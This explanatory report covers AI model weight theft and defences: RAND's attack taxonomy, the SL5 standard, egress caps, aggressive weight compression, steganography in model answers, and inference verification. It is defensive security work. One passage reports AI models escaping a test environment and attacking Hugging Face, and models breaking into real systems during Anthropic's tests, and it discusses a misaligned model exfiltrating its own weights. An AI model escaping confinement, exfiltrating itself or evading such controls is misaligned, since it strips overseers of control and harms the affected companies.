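# Security projects that would make AI models harder to steal, and who has worked on them

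## What model theft is and who might attempt it

Model theft means copying an AI model, or the abilities and know-how behind it, without its developer's permission. The most direct form is taking the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A developer starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, which contain most of what the developer paid for in training. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep these files private and sell access to the running model.

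A copy of the weights file works as well as the original. To run a model, an operator loads the weights into accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and passes a user's text through them to calculate an answer piece by piece. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can do the same if they also know the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret, and the research organisation RAND (2024) thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words.

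A thief can also use the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, explained that a developer can monitor requests to its own service but not to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Refusals that the developer trained into the model do not help much either, because a thief can remove them with a little further training. Nevo thought that a stolen model partly loses its value for economic competition between countries once the next generation appears, though the theft might still be worth years of advantage. But the existence of a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one less useful to someone who wants to do something terrible with it.

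### Where the copies sit

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use by the company's staff, service to the public, and installation on the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself. Each setting needs at least one copy of the model, and a popular service needs many, spread over the inference servers that hold the weights and answer requests. Training also produces intermediate snapshots, backup systems make duplicates, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it, so there may be copies that the security team doesn't know about.

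Model weights in service are harder to protect than a file a company seldom needs, which it could encrypt and lock in a vault. Customers expect answers over the internet at any hour, and the chips have to read the weights for every piece of every answer. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but ordinary accelerators do their arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that use AI, treats a model's move into service as the point where its exposure grows, because the model is now connected to other infrastructure and to outside networks.

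### Weights, abilities and methods

Instead of taking a model's file, a rival can send the model a large number of questions through its public interface and train a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it produces an imitation rather than a copy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three American agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

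A thief can also steal methods, the techniques and design know-how that let a developer build a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with stealing weights. A thief who has the weights has a working model immediately, without doing any research. A training method can be applied to many generations of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also far harder to contain, since some can be explained in a short conversation.

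### RAND's map of attacks and attackers

Most discussion of model theft uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report draws on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. All of the examples below except the last are real incidents.

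| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer; a fix had existed for more than two years |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 an attacker got into Uber with deceptive messages aimed at particular people |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
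| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with permissions that were too broad |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in Ray, a software framework that many AI companies use, let attackers compromise models and steal computing power |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 kinds of malware used USB devices to reach networks with no internet connection |
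| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight janitors put devices that record keystrokes on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Attackers compromised the software firm SolarWinds and through it reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon |
| Human intelligence | 5 | An employee takes a bribe to copy a file |

The list is an argument by analogy, since none of its examples was a theft of a leading lab's weights. The techniques worked against banks, ministries and technology companies, some of which took security seriously, so a lab should expect them too.

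Five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, rank attackers by their combined skill, money, time and prior access. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these capacities. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely stop an attacker at OC3.

| Attacker | Size of the operation | Who this covers | What the matching security level asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: the ordinary protections of modern software and cloud providers |
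| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: good industry practice everywhere, with no blind spots |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
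| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state | Many intelligence agencies in their routine work | SL4: the critical safeguards in hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

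The highest level, SL5, is defined more tentatively than the lower ones. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of that kind, and in 2024 *Securing AI Model Weights* said that nobody could yet build one.

Nevo and colleagues also asked their experts how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed at each attack. They assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences, plus whatever specific defence the attack was meant to defeat. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score is not the probability of a completed theft. Amateurs' highest score is 3, which they get on only three vectors: out-of-date software, tricking employees, and credentials that someone left exposed. OC5 attackers score 5 on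 20 of the 38 vectors. Nine vectors (eight in the report's text) score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for states. These include planting a job candidate, defeating a building's electronic locks and cameras, and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or calculation time.

Bribery shows the sharpest jump, from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, and Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show why. Suppose a lab lets 50 people read the weights, and its chief executive is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, which Nevo considered more trust than anyone could have in 50 employees. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

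RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not an average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their views were similar on ordinary hacking and on weaker attackers, but varied widely on side channels and on how many zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) a state can use at once. RAND suspects that the estimates are too low, because many of its national-security interviewees said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some scores are also out of date. In 2024 the experts gave distillation a 2 at both OC3 and OC4, marked as liable to change very fast, and by September 2026 three government agencies were warning that it was being practiced on an industrial scale.

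The experts disagreed most about what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues took a position between these two views, and warned that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy.

### The SL5 Task Force, and AI models as thieves

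The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 to get that development started early. It is a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, and Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, according to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026 the group published a first draft of a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to give AI labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. It assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

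Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a misaligned or compromised AI model might try to exfiltrate itself, that is, to move its own weights out of the lab. RAND's scale does not include this threat. They class it as an insider threat and expect most defences against states to help with it, but the first draft contains no measures designed for it.

The idea has since become less speculative. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the models had first broken out of a testing environment. A model would have to do more than this to copy its own weights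 to an outside machine, but escaping a confined environment and breaking into another company's computers are two of the skills it would need.

### What is on the public record

As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole its weights, but models have leaked. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count: Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

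The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Stealing a model only requires copying its files, so nothing goes missing. State-backed intruders often stay hidden for years. By the estimate Nevo gave, the SolarWinds attackers were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. A lab that discovered a theft might also have reasons not to disclose it.

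### Why theft may be preventable

Two facts favour the defender, and most of the project ideas in this field rest on one or the other.

In 2024 RAND put the weight files of the leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. A two-terabyte file is as big as some 330 million written answers of a thousand words, each about six kilobytes. Smuggling it out at one megabyte per second would take 23 days. A defender who limits or measures outgoing data therefore has a good chance of slowing the theft or noticing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that methods don't have this protection. The keys that unlock an encrypted copy don't have it either. Many experts told RAND that a side channel is too slow to carry away a whole model, but it can carry away a key, which is tiny.

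Machines that hold weights also do predictable work. An inference server receives text, puts it through the same arithmetic each time, and sends text back. It does not need to open email, browse the web or install newly downloaded programs. A defender can therefore block nearly everything else, estimate fairly well how much data should leave, and repeat some of the calculations on a trusted machine to check that the answers match. RAND also points out that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights freely, so a narrow interface can stand between the user and the file. The argument is weaker for research and training, where people change the code all the time. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping training, and anything else that touches the weights directly, in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building and run only approved code.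 AI models would run their research experiments outside the enclaves.

A security project is worth proposing if it closes a route that other defences leave open and a lab could adopt it without stopping its work. RAND's attack vectors are often independent routes to the same file, so blocking one does not block the others. A lab could patch every server and still lose its model through a forgotten backup. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most over those that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's way around the disagreement is the narrow interface, which lets many researchers experiment with the model while very few are able to copy it.

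## Capping how much data can leave the servers

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected group of machines in a given time. Because weight files are so large, the limit delays even a thief who has broken into an inference server and can read them.

To cap outbound data, a lab first puts the machines that hold weights in their own part of the network. It closes every outbound connection except a few exits where equipment counts the traffic, since even one uncounted exit would let data bypass the cap. Engineers then measure how much data leaves in normal use, including busy hours, and set the cap somewhat above that. When traffic exceeds the cap, the equipment raises an alarm, slows the connection or cuts it.

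Unlike most monitoring, counting bytes doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack, because encrypted or disguised data uses up the cap as fast as any other data. The mechanism is also simple enough to check. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) suggests that it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire of limited capacity.

### How long a theft would take

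A short formula gives the delay:

time to steal = (file size × compression factor) / (permitted rate × share the thief can use)

The compression factor is the file's size after the thief compresses it, divided by its original size, so 1 means no compression. The share is the fraction of the permitted traffic that the thief can fill with stolen data. It is normally well below 1, because customers' answers use the same exits and customers notice when answers stop arriving.

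Rinberg estimates that a leading model takes up about 1 terabyte and that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. The second figure is a rough extrapolation from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. With those numbers, a thief using the whole link would need one day to copy out the model. Each of the next three rows below changes only one quantity from the first row.

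| Change | Calculation | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|
| None: 1 TB file, cap of 1 TB a day, whole link, no compression | 1 / (1 × 1) | 1 day |
| The lab lowers the cap to 0.1 TB a day | 1 / (0.1 × 1) | 10 days |
| The thief can use only 1% of the traffic | 1 / (1 × 0.01) | 100 days |
| The thief shrinks the file to a sixteenth | (1 × 1/16) / (1 × 1) | 1.5 hours |
| All three at once | (1 × 1/16) / (0.1 × 0.01) | 62.5 days |

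One reader of the post objected that the one-day figure is too pessimistic, since somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed that a thief would probably be able to use only part of the link's capacity, but likes the figure because it holds even if every other defence has failed. The reader also pointed out that a cap has to leave room for traffic peaks, and Rinberg suggested allowing short bursts but fixing the total for the day. Another reader estimated that the daily text from one data centre and the size of a model are both 1 to 10 terabytes, which leaves the basic delay at about a day.

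### From Greenblatt's proposal to Anthropic's controls

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (2024) that if a lab's servers send out less data in total than the size of the model's weights, even a thief who controls all the servers can't get the model out over the network. Greenblatt gave several reasons to think a lab could send out so little. A lab that expected its best model to write vastly more text than it had read in training would do better to spend the money on training a better model. Customers' questions don't add to the total, because they are incoming data. Text also compresses well, especially if a weaker model on the receiving side can predict most of it. For example, if a future model of 100 terabytes wrote a short book for every person on Earth, the books would take up about 10 terabytes with very optimistic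 compression.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that this could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. A reply to the post, now titled *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, called the comparable size of outflow and weights "a core assumption" of the method. Rinberg's estimates do not fit this assumption well, because they have the outflow matching the weights in a day, while Greenblatt was thinking of a model's whole period of service. But the estimates cover all of OpenAI's text, and the company's most capable model presumably generates only part of it.

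Today, a cap can only delay a theft. Rinberg describes the danger of a theft that is over before anyone can react, for example if an intruder takes over 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. A cap stretches such a theft to days or weeks, long enough for people to notice and respond. Monitoring then has to slow the thief further, ideally so that the theft takes about two years, by which time newer models may have made the stolen one less valuable.

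Anthropic is the only lab in this report known to use such a cap. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new measures. Most of the others follow existing practice in the security industry, but Anthropic considered this one more experimental. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. To introduce them, Anthropic also had to find out where its data was going, which it said improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

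Anthropic expected to tighten the cap "over time" until a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being caught. It said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the cap was a step towards that. Nine months later, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that the controls make large thefts of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. But it still did not intend its protections to stop capable state attackers, or insiders with access to systems that process weights.

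Anthropic again listed egress limits in its August 2026 risk report, as one of ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. Its descriptions of egress limits give no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot put one into the formula.

### Sending less, so that the cap can be lower

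The cap has to leave room for the answers customers need, so the lab can set it lower if it makes those answers smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much smaller they can be made. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

The safest method compresses answers without losing any information. The lab puts a copy of the same small, unimportant model on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the prediction, so predictable words take almost no data to send. On real conversations with chatbots, this reduced answers to 18% of their original size, or to 9% when the small model had extra training on the topic. In the example above, that would turn one day into about five, or about ten with the extra training.

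If the customer doesn't need the exact wording, the large model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, this cut answers to about 4% of their original size. A more extreme method works like Twenty Questions. A small model attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and only the large model's ten one-bit answers leave the servers. Those ten bits are less than half a percent of the size of a normal answer, and Rinberg calculates that a cap based on this method would hold off a thief for 250 days.

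It doesn't work reliably enough for that. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on problems that Claude Haiku, the small model, got wrong and the larger Claude Opus got right. With this method, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% of them on easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Haiku solved 7.9% of the problems it had previously missed when Opus gave it ten answers, and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. Even the lossless method is hard to engineer, because both copies of the small model must calculate exactly the same predictions, and tiny numerical differences between chips can garble everything that follows. A tenfold reduction looks like a reasonable goal for a product that customers would accept, but anything near a hundredfold is still research.

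### A cap in hardware

The SL5 draft standard takes the idea furthest. Its control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", comes from a US government catalogue of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues add their own guidance to it. They want hardware to enforce a fixed maximum rate on all data leaving a weight enclave, the isolated group of machines that handles the weights. They also want alarms, traffic analysis and searches for hidden data, but the hardware would still limit how much a thief could take if all of these failed.

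This cap is easier to apply than Anthropic's because the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and no public customers. The enclave only has to send results to the lab's own staff and systems. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less. The enclave can delete a model's reasoning text, which is often much longer than the answer, and send only the answer. It can combine results and send a summary. The lab can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The most capable model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

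The draft leaves the rate to be chosen according to the size of the model and the attacker the lab has in mind. Under the formula, a cap of about 2.7 gigabytes a day would make a 1-terabyte file take a year to steal if the thief used the whole link. If the thief can compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the cap would have to fall to about 170 megabytes a day, or some 28 million words of plain text. That could be plenty for plans and summaries, but it is far too little for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues say the weights must be substantially larger than the outputs the enclave has to send, and a lab for which this isn't true needs other controls.

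### How small stolen weights can get

Thieves can compress a model further than its developer would. Developers already often store each parameter (one of the learned numbers) in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, but their compressed model still has to run fast. A thief can accept a file that is useless until it has had more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two open models much further than usual, repaired them with a little training, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

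| Model | Bits per parameter | Size against the 16-bit original | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | about 1/8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | about 1/14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | about 1/28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | about 1/5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | about 1/7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | about 1/11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam when shrunk to about a fourteenth of its size (the paper rounds this to a sixteenth), and repairing it took only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. But it also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the exam score understates the damage. The larger model lost 22 points at an eleventh of its size. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but these results aren't enough to tell.

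Brown and colleagues say weights can be made 16 to 100 times smaller "with minimal trade-offs". The upper end is much less certain. It rests on Llama-3-70B, a larger model whose compressed weights stayed very close to the originals even at a 160th of the size, but the team did not have the resources to test what the compressed model could still do. The result suggests that large models may be easier to compress, which would make them easier to steal. The gain is smaller if the lab already stores its weights compactly. Compressing to 1.15 bits per parameter makes the file about 14 times smaller if the weights start at 16 bits, but only about 3.5 times smaller if they start at 4.

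The study then estimates how long a theft would take. It assumes a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, and 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what they receive, which comes to 0.02% of all traffic. These are the times that follow from the study's assumptions:

| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights at 1/32 of their size |
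|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 4 months | under 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

So the paper's claim that compression cuts the time "from months to days" fits a service that sends images. For a service that sends only text, compression cuts the time from 16 years to half a year.

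How much that matters depends on how likely the lab is to notice the theft. If the chance of noticing it on any given day is *p*, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assume a chance of 0.1% a day, which means a thief sending compressed weights through a text service succeeds 83% of the time. At 1% a day, the thief succeeds 15% of the time. Better detection might therefore help a lab as much as a much lower cap. The 0.1% is a guess, and the calculation treats it as fixed, although a thief who moves more data should be easier to spot.

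The team also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves:

- **Training the model to resist compression** made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.
- **Regularly rearranging the weights**, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen at different times. The team found a way to undo this for a single layer at little cost. Recovering a whole model looked much harder.
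- **Watermarking** hides a short code in the weights that records where and when the lab made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training intact. Nobody has tested it against a thief who tries to remove it.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust. It could help a lab prove that a model is stolen and identify which copy leaked, though it does nothing to prevent the theft.

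### Where a cap fails

The most obvious weakness, shown in the table above, is that a service that streams video sends out so much data that a stolen model barely adds to it. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, voice and video. The servers holding the valuable weights then only have to send out text-sized amounts of data. This doesn't help if a single model produces both the text and the images.

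Labs also have legitimate reasons to move weights, such as copying each new model to the data centres that will serve it. Counting bytes can't distinguish these transfers from theft, and if a lab lifts the cap for a transfer, a thief could use that time to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry any data above the limit on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

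A cap may not stop a thief who can stay hidden for months. In the worked example, a lab with a low cap still lost its model in about two months to a thief confined to 1% of the traffic, and the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for around fourteen months. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a 0.64-terabyte model leaking at 128 bytes per user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion sessions a month.

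The obvious remedy is to reduce the share of traffic a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, which lets a message leave an inference server only if it matches an incoming request. The thief then has to hide the data in answers to real requests, where a lab can look for it. But *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) points out that even a very low rate is enough to steal passwords and encryption keys. A cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, or an intruder from running the model on the lab's own machines.

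### Projects that would make caps stronger

**Network hardware with a guaranteed maximum rate.** The closest existing products come from organisations that handle classified information. Defendable Technologies' *Security Target*, a document written for a formal security evaluation, describes an optical link that lets data travel in only one direction and blocks even covert signals in the other. Cliché and colleagues describe "cross-domain solutions", systems that control what may pass between networks with different classifications. A lab could use a one-way link to bring in requests and software, but the model's answers still have to get out. The lab therefore also needs an outbound link with a maximum rate that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot raise, and that limit must be as well tested as the optical link's one-way flow.

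**Inventory of outbound data flows.** For each flow, a lab would record the destination, the normal volume, the reason and the person responsible, and close any flow that nobody can explain. The US National Security Agency's *Network and Environment Pillar* makes a similar recommendation, telling organisations to keep a full list of approved systems and code sources when they write network access rules. The lab's inventory has to include outside contractors. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in another company's test environment.

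**Limits for training clusters.** Greenblatt, Rinberg and Brown all worked on inference servers, where outgoing data rises and falls with customer demand. A training cluster has no customers and, apart from the weights, mainly needs to send out progress logs and test results, so its cap could in principle be far lower. The SL5 draft puts training behind the same kind of hardware limit but doesn't give a number. Normal traffic is also hard to define because researchers change their code every day. A lab could start by recording everything a cluster sends out during a few ordinary training runs, then work out which transfers a lower cap would have blocked and whether anyone needed them.

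## Checking that model answers carry no hidden data

An egress limit must let customers' answers through, so a thief who controls an inference server could try to send the weights out hidden in those answers. Steganography, or hiding data in material that looks ordinary, works well with text from a language model. At many points in a sentence more than one word would fit, and the choice between two words can encode a 0 or a 1. Someone who reads only the finished text is unlikely to notice.

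The most developed defence is inference verification, in which the lab regenerates some answers on a trusted machine and checks that they come out the same. Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues set it out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which they published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. The server calculates each choice of word from the model's output and a number known as the seed, so a second run with the same model, question and seed should give almost the same answer. If a thief changes words to carry data, the answer no longer fits its seed.

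### How a seed determines the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks a token at random, favouring those with higher scores. Many servers do this with the Gumbel-max method. They use a seed to generate a random number for each token, add it to the token's score, and choose the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it.

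Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Next token | Score | Probability | Random number, seed A | Total, seed A | Random number, seed B | Total, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | −0.30 | 1.70 |
| clear | 1.2 | 27% | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.71 |
| grey | 0.5 | 13% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With seed A, the server outputs "blue", which wins by a full point. With seed B, it outputs "clear", which beats "blue" by only 0.01.

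### Why honest runs still differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers for each score, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is how many customers' requests it is processing together. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace the variation between runs to this rounding combined with changing batch sizes. Different chips and software also change the order. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, can vary more, because a tiny difference may send a token through different parts.

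In the example, a rounding error that raised the score of "blue" by 0.02 would change the winner under seed B but not under seed A. Honest runs therefore differ mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they repeated a run with the same seed, even on different hardware. Where tokens differed, usually only two or three candidates were plausible.

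Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a commercial service. They sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with a fixed seed and mapped where the answers diverged. At about 95% of the points on the map, every answer continued with the same token, and nearly all the other points had two continuations. On their own machines, where they controlled the load, Llama-3.1-8B had a single continuation at 99.8% of points. If the lab checks everything else, a thief can hide data only in this remaining variation.

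### The procedure

1. **Logging.** A gateway between the inference server and the internet records every request and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and code. It also enforces the one-in-one-out rule.
2. **Selection.** A process that the thief can neither predict nor influence picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. **Re-running.** An isolated verification server feeds each question and its logged answer through a trusted copy of the model. At every position it works out which token the seed would have given after the words before it.
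4. **Scoring.** The verification server flags tokens that an honest run would hardly ever produce, and the security team investigates if there are too many.

The verification server processes the whole logged answer in one pass, which is 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. The server doesn't generate its own version because the two texts would diverge after the first difference.

The lab also needs to check relatively few answers. If a fraction *p* of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the thief hides data in 1% of answers, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including one, however many answers the service sends. If the thief uses only 0.01%, the lab needs to check about 46,000 for the same chance. The lab must still recognise the tampered answer, which is harder than sampling it.

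### Which tokens pass

For each token, the verification server estimates the fixed-seed likelihood, the probability that an honest run with this seed would have produced the token once rounding errors are taken into account. A simple version of the estimate is:

likelihood ≈ Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

The gap is how far the token's total falls below the winning total, and σ is the typical size of the rounding errors the lab wants to allow for. Φ gives the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below a given value. The winning token has no gap, so its likelihood is 0.5. If σ is 0.1, "blue" under seed B gets 0.47, while "grey" under seed B and both losing tokens under seed A get less than one in a trillion. The lab sets a threshold and flags any token below it, so it would accept two tokens under seed B and one under seed A.

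This makes it possible to calculate how much data a thief can hide in an answer. If *k* tokens would pass at some position, the choice between them carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero when only one token passes and one bit when two do. A 100-token answer with one acceptable token at 97 positions and two at the other three can therefore carry three bits, or 0.03 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens would carry about 16 bits per token.

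The likelihood estimate makes mistakes. In tests with a Qwen model, it gave about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens the worst possible score. The team therefore added a second criterion, the token's rank by its original score. A token with a low likelihood is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices (the top eight, for instance) and "dangerous" otherwise.

### The security game and its bound

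The paper describes theft as a game in order to prove a limit that holds for every hiding technique. A thief inside the server and an accomplice outside can agree on any plan beforehand. A referee then draws *n* random bits and gives them to the thief, along with the seed. The bits stand in for the weights because nobody can guess or compress them. The thief writes an answer and loses if the lab's check flags it. Otherwise, the accomplice receives the answer and the seed, and wins by recovering all *n* bits.

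Theorem 5.1 limits the chance of winning. Let the answer have ℓ tokens, and let τ be the average surprise per token that the lab tolerates, measured in bits. (An answer with a likelihood of 2^−10 has 10 bits of surprise.) Then:

chance of winning, beyond blind guessing ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^*n*

An answer of ℓ tokens passes only if its likelihood is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is the tolerance in bits per token. Likelihoods cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass, and the thief can send at most that many different messages. For a 500-token answer with a tolerance of 0.1 bits per token, this limits the thief to about 50 bits. The chance of getting 1,000 random bits through is at most one in 2^950.

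This limits only the speed of a leak, because a patient thief can send another 50 bits in the next answer. The theorem also limits the false alarm rate, but that limit is useless in practice because it falls below 100% only when the tolerance is above about 16 bits per token, which lets the thief write anything. The lab has to measure its false alarm rate instead.

Two other theorems give tighter limits if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. One assumes that a trusted machine releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token, so the server cannot search ahead for an answer that carries its message.

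### What the first tests found

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They collected answers with no hidden data, up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts, then used them to set thresholds and counted the bits that any thief could send without failing the check. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could send less than 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In the paper's example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through "1000Gb" of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. "Gb" must mean gigabytes here, since at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days even without the check.

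The false-alarm rate was below 0.01% of honest tokens. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 10⁻², or 1%, but it probably omits a percent sign, because the body gives 10⁻²% and the plots also use percentages. Even at 0.01%, about one honest 500-token answer in 20 would contain a false alarm.

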